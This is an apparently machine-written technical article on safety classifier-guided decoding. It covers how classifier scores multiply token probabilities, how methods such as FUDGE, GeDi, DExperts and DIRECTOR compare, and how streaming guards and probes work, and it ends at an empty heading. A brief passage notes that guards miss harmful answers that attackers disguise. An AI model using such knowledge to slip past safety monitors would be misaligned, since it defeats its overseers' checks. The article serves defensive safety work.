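# Multiplying a language model's token probabilities by a safety classifier's scores during decoding

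## How a classifier's score enters the choice of the next token

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. In classifier-guided decoding, a second model, usually a smaller one, estimates for each candidate token how likely the response is to turn out safe. The program multiplies each token's probability by this estimate, rescales the results so that they sum to one, and draws from the new distribution. The language model needs no retraining. Researchers developed the technique between about 2017 and 2021, mostly to control topic, sentiment and toxicity, and it is now one of several ways to make a chatbot's output safer. Whether it protects better than adding the two scores or blocking whole responses depends on the system's design and the classifier's accuracy.

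### From logits to a sampled token

*Tokens* are words or fragments of words. The *generator* is the language model whose probabilities the system adjusts, and the *prefix* is the user's prompt plus the response so far. Given a prefix, the generator computes a real number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

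*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the prefix "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program samples one word according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats the process. Most systems sample because always choosing the most likely word produces generic, repetitive text.

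Developers routinely adjust these probabilities, most often with temperature, a constant that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02. But temperature uses only the generator's own logits, so it treats a dangerous token and a harmless one alike if they start with the same probability. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the generator.

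### What the safety classifier supplies

A *safety classifier* takes in a text and outputs a probability that the text is safe. Many current classifiers are language models that answer with a label, so getting a probability from one takes an extra step. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) takes the logits of the two label tokens, S for safe and U for unsafe, and applies softmax to those two alone. A logit of 2 for S and 0 for U would give a probability of 0.88 that the text is safe.

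*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) attaches a small linear layer to the final hidden state of a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. The layer outputs a probability of "unsafe" at every position in the response, so a single pass through the text scores every prefix. One minus this probability is the probability of "safe". The earlier version wrote out a label instead, and doing so after every token would have multiplied the computation by the label's length.

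For steering, a numerical score is much more useful than a safe-or-unsafe label. A reply that begins "The lock on a door like this" can go on to recommend a locksmith or explain how to break in. *ProbGuard* (2026) notes that one prefix may lead to both safe and unsafe responses, and that a discrete label cannot express this uncertainty.

The sampler needs a forecast of whether the finished response will be safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the *safety value* of a prefix as the probability that the finished response will be safe if the generator continues from that prefix unaided. This value depends on the generator as well as the text, since two generators can continue the same sentence in very different ways. A classifier can only estimate it, and the estimate for a prefix with one candidate token added is that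 candidate's *safety score*. The scores have good *calibration* if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of prefixes scored 0.8 lead to safe responses.

### Why multiply

The case for multiplication comes from Bayes' rule. Write x for the prefix, w for a candidate token, and "safe" for the event that the finished response is safe. Now consider the probability that the generator produces w next *and* ends with a safe response. One way to work it out is to take the probability of w and multiply it by the probability of a safe ending after w, which gives P(w | x) × P(safe | x, w). Another is to take the probability of a safe ending from x and multiply it by the share of those safe endings that have w as their next token, which gives P(safe | x) × P(w | x, safe). The two products are equal, and dividing both by P(safe | x) leaves

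P(w | x, safe) = P(w | x) × P(safe | x, w) / P(safe | x)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so rescaling the results to sum to 1 removes it. The probability of a token, given that the text will be safe, is therefore proportional to the generator's probability for that token times the safety value after it. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses this factorisation with any attribute that a classifier can recognise in place of safety.

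If the program repeats the step at every token and the safety values are exact, the result is the *conditioned distribution*, which is the generator's own distribution over whole responses, restricted to the safe ones and renormalised. It removes the unsafe responses and keeps the relative frequencies of all the others. Real classifiers only approximate it. Yang and Klein say that their method cannot guarantee the attribute, because the classifier's output is an estimate and they score only the 200 most likely candidates at each step.

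Here is one step with numbers. The generator offers four tokens, and its favourite usually leads somewhere harmful.

| Token | Generator's probability | Safety score | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.0100 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.1800 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.1350 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.13 |

This is called *reweighting*. The products sum to 0.3725, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Token A's probability drops from 1/2 to about 1/37. B becomes the most likely token despite a mediocre score of 0.60, because the generator's probabilities still count. D stays fairly unlikely for the same reason, even though it has the best score.

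If the scores are accurate, the sum, 0.3725, is the safety value of the prefix before the step, written P(safe | x) in the formula. A token gains probability exactly when its score is above this sum. Reweighting only this step and sampling later tokens from the unmodified generator would raise the chance of a safe response from 0.37 to 0.74. About one response in four would still be unsafe, mostly after token B, which leads to an unsafe response 40% of the time.

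Rescaling also has the drawback that only the ratios between the scores matter. Halving all four scores would leave the last column unchanged. If all four were 0.02, the result would be the generator's original probabilities, even though every option would be bad.

### Multiplying probabilities and adding logarithms

Code for this step usually adds log-probabilities, which confuses people, but this is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Yang and Klein, like most programmers, use log-probabilities because they make very small numbers easier to handle. For token A, the natural logarithm of 0.50 is −0.693 and that of 0.02 is −3.912. They add up to −4.605, and e to that power is 0.010, the product in the table. Softmax then exponentiates and rescales the sums for all candidates at once.

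Adding the raw score to a token's logit is a different rule from adding the score's logarithm. For example, the logarithm of a zero score is minus infinity, which rules the token out whatever its logit, while adding the zero itself leaves the logit unchanged.

### "And" versus "or"

*Products of Experts* (Hinton, 1999) describes the general form of this calculation. A *product of experts* multiplies the probabilities that several models give to each option and renormalises the results. Hinton's example for language is a sentence model in which one expert enforces agreement of tenses and another enforces agreement in number between subject and verb. The product requires a good sentence to satisfy both. A *mixture*, which takes a weighted average of the models' distributions instead, keeps an option likely if even one of the models favours it.

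The safety classifier counts as an expert even though its scores for the four tokens add up to 2.47 rather than 1. Hinton requires only that an expert give each option a positive number, since the numbers can be normalised afterwards. Normalising the four scores and averaging them equally with the generator's probabilities gives token A a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.03 under the product. Even if the classifier scored token A at zero, its probability would be 0.25, because the average always includes half of the generator's original 0.50.

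In a product, a zero from any one component makes the combined probability zero. This property, the *veto*, is the main attraction of multiplying for safety purposes. In his lecture slides *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models*, Hinton (2013) warns that a product should therefore not contain overconfident experts. If the classifier wrongly gives a harmless token a score near zero, the generator has practically no way to restore it, however well it fits the sentence.

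### Where the method came from

The idea grew out of *weighted decoding*. In *Hafez*, an interactive poetry generator, Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017) added a weighted sum of word features to each word's log-probability. One feature marked words the user wanted banned, with a weight of −5, and another marked curse words. Adding −5 to a word's log-probability is equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 0.007.

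*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied the same formula to small talk. Its features were attached to single words, so a penalty on question words also discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit". Strong weights produced nonsense. A strong weight favoring unusual words turned a reply to someone studying law into a string of rare tokens. The single-word problem would be severe for a safety filter made from word lists, since most words that occur in harmful instructions also occur in harmless ones.

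*Plug and Play Language Models*, or PPLM (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), uses a trained classifier instead of word features. Its target distribution is p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x), where x is the text and a is the desired attribute. At each token, PPLM takes 3 to 10 small gradient steps that change the generator's internal activations to make the attribute more likely, then samples from the resulting distribution. It therefore does not multiply token probabilities by the classifier's scores directly. A single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters was enough. The gradient steps alone led to unrealistic word sequences that the classifier still scored highly, so PPLM also pulls the output back towards that of the unmodified model.

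PPLM's gradient steps were slow. Using GPT2-XL, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM and 0.06 for the generator alone. Their own method, *GeDi*, took 0.095 seconds because it instead multiplies the output probabilities by a power of the classifier's probability. The exponent, called the *strength*, sets how much weight the safety score gets relative to the generator's probabilities. *FUDGE* (April 2021) used a classifier trained on prefixes and no exponent, since any strength other than one departs from Bayes' rule. A month later, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used the ratio of two small language models' token probabilities as the multiplier.

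### How it differs from fine-tuning and from an output gate

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, separates methods that act during training from methods that act during generation. Fine-tuning acts during training by changing the generator's weights. Einbinder and colleagues note that it is expensive, can reduce general abilities, and must be repeated whenever the objective or the underlying model changes. Reweighting acts during generation and needs only output probabilities from the generator. A developer can therefore switch to a newer generator that uses the same tokens, although the safety values were estimated for the old generator and may need re-estimating. The classifier must also run at every step of every response, which adds computation.

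An *output gate* also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it operates outside the sampler and does not change token probabilities. The streaming classifier in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as the model writes the response, so that the surrounding system can interrupt. The options in *SentGuard* (2026) include stopping the generation and replacing the rest with a refusal. Einbinder and colleagues observe that a blocking gate does not guide the generator toward what it should write instead.

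Gating and reweighting both aim to sample from the same conditioned distribution. A gate that discards unsafe responses and has the generator try again until one passes does this exactly, provided it classifies responses correctly. On average, this takes 2.7 attempts when the safety value is 0.37, which is tolerable, but 100 when it is 0.01. Reweighting takes a single attempt, but it relies on predictions about unfinished text, whereas the gate classifies the finished response. Reweighting also alters probabilities throughout the response, so it risks *unnecessary intervention*, a change to a response that would have been safe without it. Such changes can reduce helpfulness or fluency, or worsen the style.

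The builder of a reweighting system first has to decide how to estimate a safety score for unfinished text, for many candidate tokens at once, without too much computation. The next decisions are how to combine the score with the generator's probability and how strongly to weight it. A *token threshold* is an alternative to reweighting that removes every candidate scoring below a cutoff and leaves the others in proportion. Because a series of individually sensible choices can still produce an unsafe response, the builder also has to decide how to correct each choice for what may follow it. Then the classifier needs calibrating, and the system needs a *fallback*, such as a refusal, for steps at which no candidate is acceptable. The system can then be tested, first on ordinary prompts and then against people trying to defeat it.

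## Obtaining a safety score for unfinished text

Bayes' rule requires P(safe | x, w), the probability that the finished response will be safe if candidate token w comes next. Some classifiers predict this. Others detect whether the text is already harmful, and many are trained only on complete responses. Any of them can output a number between 0 and 1 to multiply by the token probabilities, but only a prediction about the finished response satisfies the formula.

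### Eventual harm and harm so far

The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains nothing harmful yet, but most completions would be harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Predict, Don't React* to contrast forecasting with *boundary detection*, which looks for the first point at which a response has already become unsafe. They class the streaming version of Qwen3Guard as a boundary detector because its training labels switch from safe to unsafe or controversial at that point.

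Boundary detection suits an output gate, which only has to stop a response before much of it reaches the user. It gives a sampler very little information for choosing between tokens. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the generator has two possible openings. "Sure" has probability 0.8 and leads to a harmful answer nine times in ten, while "Sorry" has probability 0.2 and does so one time in twenty. Neither word is harmful in itself, so a boundary detector scores both at about 1. The token probabilities stay the same, and the chance of a safe response is 27%. Multiplying instead by each opening's true probability of leading to a safe response, 0.10 and 0.95, gives 0.08 and 0.19. After normalization, the probability of "Sure" drops to 30%, and the chance of a safe response rises to 70% even if the sampler makes no further adjustments.

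The boundary detector would act later, at the first harmful word. By then the generator assigns most of its probability to harmful continuations, so the sampler has to choose among harmless continuations that the generator rates as unlikely.

Yang and Klein tested something close to this difference when they steered GPT-2 towards topics such as space or politics. Their baseline was weighted decoding with a fixed bonus for each word on a topic list, so it rewarded only the immediate next word. FUDGE instead predicted whether a listed word would appear later in the text. On average, FUDGE's outputs contained 0.59 distinct related words from a second list that neither method had used, and the baseline's contained 0.14. Human raters gave FUDGE 4.21 out of 5 for fluency and the baseline 2.50, since the baseline often repeated the listed words. The methods also differed in that FUDGE used a trained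 predictor and the baseline a fixed bonus, and the test concerned topic rather than safety. Their poetry task also shows the effect of predicting later text. When FUDGE needed a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable, writing "clear" immediately would have put it too early, so FUDGE wrote "pretty" first and "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

### Scores trained only on complete responses

Much of the work on steering with unsuitable scores concerns *reward models*, which rate responses by how much people would prefer them. Developers usually train one on pairs of complete responses by minimising −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under this loss, a model can fit the training pairs perfectly and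 still give any score to an unfinished response.

In the extreme case, a model scores every fragment at zero and puts the whole reward on the last token. It ranks finished responses correctly, but if it were used for steering, it would leave the generator's probabilities unchanged until the final token, when almost all of the response has already been written.

A real network is unlikely to score fragments that badly, but nothing in its training corrects those scores. A safety classifier trained only on whole responses has much the same problem. It may well treat a fragment as a very short finished answer, which would make it unreliable at detecting harm in the text so far. Rashid and colleagues retrained the reward model on prefixes of every length and, on three text-generation datasets, got better results than two earlier methods that relied on full-sequence rewards.

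### Training on prefixes

In FUDGE, the most direct remedy, Yang and Klein turn every prefix of a labelled text into a training example with the same label as the finished text. A 100-token response that ends with harmful content supplies 100 examples marked unsafe, starting with the first token alone.

Labels copied in this way are noisy but correct on average. Kavumba and colleagues object that the copying marks innocent openers such as "I" and "The" as unsafe, which is true for individual examples. But "The" also begins many safe responses, and cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when the classifier's output for a prefix equals the share of texts with that prefix that ended safely. If 90% did, the best output is 0.9.

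The noise is worse for long prefixes, because a training set rarely contains two responses with the same first 50 tokens. The classifier has to generalise from similar prefixes instead. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) raises this problem for preference data, where each partial sequence usually has only one or a few completions.

A more serious problem is that a classifier trained this way predicts how the training texts would continue, whereas the safety value depends on how the generator would continue. Rashid and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, their prefix-trained reward model reflects the continuations in the preference dataset, whoever wrote them. If the training texts are forum comments and the generator is a chatbot that usually refuses, the classifier will underestimate the safety of many prefixes. Yang and Klein avoided this mismatch for poetry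 and topic control by sampling 10 million training texts from GPT2-Medium, the model they later steered.

Kavumba and colleagues reduce the noise by sampling several futures for each prefix. Their classifier, *StreamGuard*, learns from targets of the form

v = (1/M) × [O(1) + O(2) + … + O(M)]

where M is the number of sampled continuations and O(m) is the harmfulness, from 0 to 1, that a separate safety model assigns to the prefix completed by continuation m. The safety value is one minus v. They use 16 continuations per prefix, four from each of four models. If the safety model's verdicts are yes or no, a prefix with a true risk of 50% gets a target with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A prefix with a true risk of 2% gets a target of exactly zero 72% of the time. Training over many prefixes smooths out some of this error.

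StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of unsafe responses by the end of the first unsafe sentence when Llama 3 8B alone wrote the continuations, but only 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B alone did. Kavumba and colleagues prefer a mixture of models so that one guard can serve many generators, but for reweighting, the sensible source is the one generator that the classifier will steer. They also tried replacing the average with the worst of the sampled futures, which caught 95.1% in time but raised the false alarm rate on harmless responses from 4.5% to 6.8%. A worst case may be useful for a gate, but it can't be used in Bayes' rule because it is not a probability.

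The full 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses in time and missed 4.9%. The strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size flagged 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. These results modestly favour forecasting, though the two guards also differ in their underlying models and training data. The unsafe sentence comes first in 91% of the test responses, so the benchmark provides little evidence about harm that emerges late.

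*HaloGuard 2.0* points out that in typical datasets nearly every harmful response is harmful from its first token, so a guard can do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. Such a guard would still block many bad responses as an output gate, but it would have no effect in a reweighting system, because it would give every candidate the same score. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence that a guard can steer decoding, and the builder has to check that its scores differ between continuations of the same prompt.

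### Scoring thousands of candidates

Even an accurate safety classifier is slow if the sampler has to run it separately for each candidate token, since vocabularies contain 20,000 tokens or more. A classifier that processes text in both directions is slowest because it has to reprocess the whole prefix for each candidate. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) uses a model that processes text only from left to right, so it can store its work on the prefix and do just one small computation for each candidate.

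FUDGE limits computation by using a small recurrent network and a shortlist of 200 candidate tokens. In the topic experiment, cutting the shortlist to 100 lowered the average number of related words from 0.59 to 0.54, and extending it to 400 raised it only to 0.61. A shortlist of 200 therefore seems adequate for topics, but a safety filter might need a longer one, because the acceptable tokens after a dangerous request may all be unlikely.

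*GeDi* removes the need for a shortlist. One pass of a language model covers the whole vocabulary, so Krause and colleagues train one to write in two modes, desired and undesired, and convert the results into a classifier. Let p₊ be the probability that the safe mode gives to the entire text so far with w at the end, and p₋ the same for the unsafe mode. Bayes' rule gives

P(safe | x, w) = P(safe) p₊ / [P(safe) p₊ + P(unsafe) p₋]

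If the two classes are equally common and the prefix is equally likely under both modes, a token with probability 0.02 in the safe mode and 0.08 in the unsafe mode scores 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20. If the prefix is instead three times as likely under the safe mode, the same token scores 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43. Two parallel passes of the smaller model score the whole vocabulary. Krause and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 10,000 times less computation than running a left-to-right classifier on every candidate token.

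Comparing the two modes also cancels whatever they have in common. Krause and colleagues trained a model on positive and negative film reviews. When it wrote text directly, it tended to turn every prompt into a film review. It did not have this effect when used as a classifier, because a word like "cinematic" is likely in both modes and so hardly affects the ratio.

GeDi's score is in principle a forecast, because it estimates which class of finished text the prefix belongs to, but two details make it a weaker one. First, the part of the training loss that rewards correct classification uses only complete texts. Second, at step t, Krause and colleagues raise the text probabilities to the power α/t, where α is a learned constant, because this made generation more robust. Without some correction, small differences multiply over a long text until the score is stuck near 0 or 1. With this correction,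 each new token affects the score less as the response grows. This may be one reason GeDi needs such a large strength, with a recommended exponent of 30 for detoxification.

*Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, 2022) avoids training a second model. Its method runs the generator three times per token: once normally, once after a passage of polite examples and once after a passage of offensive ones. The score is the token's probability in the polite run divided by the sum of its probabilities in the polite and offensive runs. Unlike GeDi's score, it leaves out the accumulated evidence from earlier tokens, so it mainly reflects which set of examples the next token resembles.

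*DExperts* drops the classifier altogether. Liu and colleagues fine-tune one small language model on non-toxic comments, the expert, and another on toxic ones, the anti-expert. If z, z₊ and z₋ are the logits from the generator, the expert and the anti-expert, the new distribution is

softmax(z + α(z₊ − z₋))

This is the same as multiplying each token's probability by (P₊ / P₋)^α, where P₊ and P₋ are the two small models' probabilities for that token and α is the strength. For the token in the GeDi example, P₊ is 0.02 and P₋ is 0.08, so its probability is multiplied by 0.25 when α is 1.

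The DExperts ratio of expert to anti-expert probabilities can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. If the two models exactly matched the generator's own safe and unsafe continuations, the ratio would be proportional to the odds of a safe ending, p / (1 − p), whereas FUDGE uses the probability p itself. The odds are close to p when p is small, but grow much faster as p approaches 1. Multiplying by p gives tokens with safety values of 0.99 and 0.999 almost the same weight, while multiplying by the odds favours the second about tenfold. DExperts can therefore keep changing the text when every option is already acceptable.

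DExperts reduced toxicity more than GeDi did and kept the text closer to normal. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 non-toxic prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. An automatic scorer rated at least one continuation toxic for 52% of prompts with GPT-2 alone, 22% with GeDi and 12% to 13% with DExperts. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 25 to between 32 and 38 with DExperts, but to 60 with GeDi. About 650 toxic comments were enough training data for DExperts to match GeDi's toxicity. Human raters saw a smaller effect. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only ten percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic.

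### A second output on the generator

*DIRECTOR* builds the classifier into the generator. A language model's final layer converts an internal vector, the *hidden state*, into one logit per token. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, add a second layer of the same shape, which converts the same hidden state into one safety probability per token. The sampler then uses

P(w) = P_LM(w) × P_class(w)^γ / Z

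where P_LM comes from the original layer, P_class from the new one, γ is the strength and Z makes the results sum to one. One pass of the generator supplies both numbers for every candidate.

It is difficult to train a classifier to score every possible next token because a labelled text contains only one token at each position, so only one of the thousands of safety outputs receives a correction. Arora and colleagues found that it helped to pull the others towards 0.5, a neutral value.

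| Method | Extra work per token | Generation time, relative to the generator alone |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | One classifier pass for each shortlisted candidate | 9 to 38 times |
| GeDi | Two passes of a smaller language model | 1.6 to 2.9 times |
| DExperts | One pass each of two language models | 2 to 3.6 times |
| DIRECTOR | One extra output layer | 1 to 1.4 times |

These times come from different experiments on different hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful. FUDGE's range comes from Arora and colleagues, who ran it with a 300-million-parameter classifier, much larger than the network Yang and Klein used.

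The same researchers ran the best-known comparison of these designs. They used a 400-million-parameter chatbot that was trained on Reddit conversations and tended to answer abuse with more abuse. They gave it toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions and used a classifier to measure the share of safe replies. They also tested whether each method could stop the chatbot from contradicting itself. The reranker they tested generated several complete replies and kept the one its classifier rated best.

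| Method | Safe replies | Seconds per example (safety) | Non-contradictory replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.607 | 0.228 | 0.770 |
| FUDGE | 0.628 | 1.988 | 0.880 |
| Reranker | 0.746 | 0.247 | 0.870 |
| DIRECTOR | 0.903 | 0.316 | 0.921 |

Scores for reply quality on ordinary conversations barely differed. In a separate check, people judged 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies safe (71%), against 54 of 150 (36%) from the generator alone. The classifier's figures were 90% and 61%, so the gap was about as large, but people rated a much smaller share of replies safe for both systems. Arora and colleagues collected no human ratings for FUDGE or the reranker.

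The experimental details suggest that FUDGE's gain of two percentage points is only weak evidence against external classifiers in general. Arora and colleagues let FUDGE rescore only the ten most likely tokens, while Yang and Klein had used 200. After a toxic prompt, all ten may have been bad. Arora and colleagues also multiplied by FUDGE's probability directly, mentioning no exponent, while DIRECTOR used an exponent of 5. An exponent of 5 increases the advantage of a token scored 0.9 over one scored 0.5 from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 19.

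The contradiction task supports this explanation. DIRECTOR's best strength there was 1, and FUDGE, still limited to ten tokens, scored within about four points of DIRECTOR and slightly higher than the reranker. Copied labels are a less convincing explanation, since DIRECTOR learned from the same safety data. The reranker had an advantage on safety because it chose replies with the same classifier that graded them. No experiment varied the shortlist and the strength separately, so the cause remains uncertain, but the table is poor evidence that a well-tuned FUDGE would have failed.

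DIRECTOR's result depended on retraining the whole generator along with the new safety layer. When Arora and colleagues froze the generator and trained only that layer, the share of safe replies fell from 0.903 to 0.775. Retraining loses much of the convenience of steering at decoding time, and few developers would want to retrain a large current model for one safety layer.

### Probes and streaming guards

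The usual choice in 2025 and 2026 is to freeze the generator and attach a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the generator's hidden states. The simplest probe computes σ(a·h + b), where h is the hidden state and a and b are learned, so each score takes about one multiplication and one addition per element of h. Einbinder and colleagues use a probe in value-filtered decoding, and Anthropic uses probes in its streaming safeguards.

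Most of this work aims to interrupt responses. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced the Streaming Content Monitor and 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a harm label for each token. *Kelp* (2025) describes the monitor as a linear probe on the last layer and criticises its dependence on token-level labels. Kelp's own module tracks how the hidden states change over the response. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses no token-level labels. Besides adding to the cost, these labels matter for steering because a probe trained on them learns to detect the boundary where harm begins, however early in the computation it reads the text.

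A probe takes little extra computation when used as a gate, but more when used to reweight candidate tokens. In *PGuard* (2026), the pass that predicts the next token also yields a safety score, but only for the text up to the current token. A reweighting system needs scores for candidate next tokens, which the generator has not yet processed. To get a candidate's hidden state, the system has to run the large generator on that candidate. Scoring 20 candidates therefore takes 20 extra computations, though the system can batch them and reuse the stored prefix. DIRECTOR's second layer avoids this by predicting every candidate's score from the current state.

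A separate text-based guard has the same problem to a lesser degree. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the streaming guards they tested, at most a tenth of the time Llama 3 70B needs for one token. Scoring 200 candidates one after another would take between half a second and two seconds per token. Batching would cut this time considerably, but shortening the candidate list is still the obvious way to reduce it.

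Kavumba and colleagues consider it a drawback that each probe is tied to a particular model and checkpoint. This is less of a drawback for reweighting, because the safety value itself depends on the generator.

Scores on fragments are also unstable. *SentGuard* reports frequent false positives from token-level guards and waits for complete sentences instead. According to *FreoStream* (2026), guards block sensitive but harmless answers and miss harmful answers that attackers have disguised because the future text is missing. An output gate can wait for more evidence, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does by requiring two unsafe verdicts in a row. A sampler can't wait, because it must pick each token before the next one exists. Averaging over recent tokens would steady the scores, but all the candidates share those tokens, so the average would mostly shrink the differences between candidates that the sampler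 depends on.

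## Choosing how to combine the two scores

The system needs a formula that combines each candidate token's safety score with the generator's probability for that token to produce a new probability. Multiplying the two is correct under Bayes' rule when the score is an exact safety value. In practice, scores are estimates, and some are rewards rather than probabilities, so researchers have used several other formulas. The formulas differ most in how they treat a token with a high probability from the generator and a low score from the classifier.

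### The rules side by side

Here p is the generator's probability of a candidate and s is the candidate's safety score. The *power rule* gives each candidate the weight p × s^γ, where γ is the strength and γ = 1 gives the plain product. The *exponential rule* uses p × e^(λs), where λ is the strength. An *average* mixes the generator's distribution with a second one, made in this example by dividing each safety score by the sum of the scores. A *token threshold* replaces p with zero for candidates below the cutoff. Every rule ends by rescaling the weights to sum to one.

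The table applies each rule to the four tokens from the earlier example, which score 0.02, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95. The last column assumes that the scores are accurate and that the unmodified generator writes everything after this token.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Chance of a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 37% |
| Power, strength 1 | 2.7% | 48% | 36% | 13% | 74% |
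| Power, strength 2 | 0.07% | 39% | 44% | 16% | 79% |
| Exponential, strength 2 | 19% | 36% | 33% | 12% | 63% |
| Exponential, strength 4.7 | 2.7% | 25% | 51% | 21% | 81% |
| Equal average | 25% | 27% | 26% | 22% | 61% |
| Cutoff at 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 73% |

Squaring the scores nearly eliminates token A, while the exponential rule with the same nominal strength leaves it at 19%. Raising the exponential strength to 4.7 lowers A to 2.7%, its probability under the plain product, but leaves B with only about half the probability it has under that product.

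The power rule depends on ratios between scores, and the exponential rule depends on differences. C's score is 45 times A's but only 1.5 times B's, so the power rule can reduce A's probability sharply and B's only slightly. B's score is 0.30 below C's and A's is 0.88 below, so an exponential strong enough to suppress A also reduces B's probability considerably. Whether that is a fault depends on the application, since B leads to an unsafe response 40% of the time.

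### What the exponential rule optimises

The exponential rule doesn't come from Bayes' rule. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derive it by looking for the next-token distribution q that maximises

λ × (average value under q) − KL(q ‖ p)

A token's value V is the expected reward if the generator completes the response after that token. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of ln(q/p) over tokens drawn from q. It is zero when q and p are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term favours high-value tokens, and the second keeps the text close to what the generator would have written.

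Both terms are averages over q, so they combine into minus the average of ln[q / (p × e^(λV))]. Apart from a constant, this is minus the divergence between q and the normalised version of p × e^(λV). A divergence can't be negative and is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the best q is the normalised p × e^(λV).

For a single step, the exponential rule therefore gives the highest average value possible at a given distance from the generator. In the four-token example, an exponential with strength 3.5 and the plain product are about equally far from the generator, with divergences of 0.58 and 0.59. The exponential has a 76% chance of giving a safe response, and the product has a 74% chance. The product is slightly worse by this measure because it is meant to produce the generator's own distribution over safe responses rather than the highest average value.

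The two rules differ even when the reward is the logarithm of a safety probability, although e^(γ ln s) equals s^γ. Mudgal and colleagues suggest the log-likelihood of safety as a possible reward, and they use a classifier's log-probability in their harmlessness experiments. Their value function averages the logarithm over possible endings, which is different from taking the logarithm of the average. Suppose half the continuations after a token end in responses scored 0.99 and half in responses scored 0.01. The average score is 0.50, so the plain product multiplies the token's probability by 0.50. The average logarithm is −2.31, and e to that power is 0.10. Controlled Decoding with a log reward therefore penalizes tokens that can lead to both safe and unsafe responses much more heavily. If even one possible ending had a score of exactly zero, the average logarithm would be minus infinity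 and the token's probability would be zero.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* also uses the exponential rule, but its scores are plain rewards between 0 and 1. It adds β times each top candidate's reward to that candidate's logit and then applies softmax, which is the same as multiplying each probability by e^(β × reward).

### Adding to a probability or to a logit

*Alignment as Reward-Guided Search*, or ARGS, is often cited as the additive alternative. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, score each candidate as

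LM(w | x) + weight × reward

and either take the candidate with the highest total or sample from a softmax of the totals. Their definition of LM(w | x) is only "the model's assigned output", which could be a probability or a logit. Later work disagrees about it. Einbinder and colleagues write ARGS as adding to the probability, while *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes it as adding the reward to the raw logits.

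If ARGS adds the reward to a logit and then applies softmax, it follows the exponential rule and is therefore multiplicative. Adding the reward to a probability is a very different rule, as the greedy version shows. This table gives the weights at which each of the four tokens has the highest total, using the safety score as the reward. Log-probabilities can replace logits because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

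| Token chosen | Score added to probability | Score added to log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Weight below 0.34 | Weight below 0.88 |
| B | 0.34 to 0.5 | 0.88 to 2.3 |
| C | 0.5 to 2 | 2.3 to 22 |
| D | Above 2 | Above 22 |

At a weight of 0.2, both versions always choose the risky token A. At a weight of 1, adding to the probability selects C and adding to the log-probability selects B. Adding to the probability also loses most of the generator's distinctions between unlikely tokens. Tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.000001 have almost the same score before the safety score is added, so a slightly higher safety score can rank the second above the first, even if that token makes no sense in the sentence.

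The sampling formula suggests that the totals contain logits rather than probabilities. With a weight of zero and a temperature of 1, logits reproduce the generator's own distribution of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% for the four tokens, whereas probabilities would give 32%, 26%, 22% and 20%. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also treats ARGS as one of a family of methods that add a weighted reward to the log-probability. A developer who wants to reproduce ARGS should confirm whether the totals use logits or probabilities before copying someone else's weight.

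### How far each rule can suppress a token

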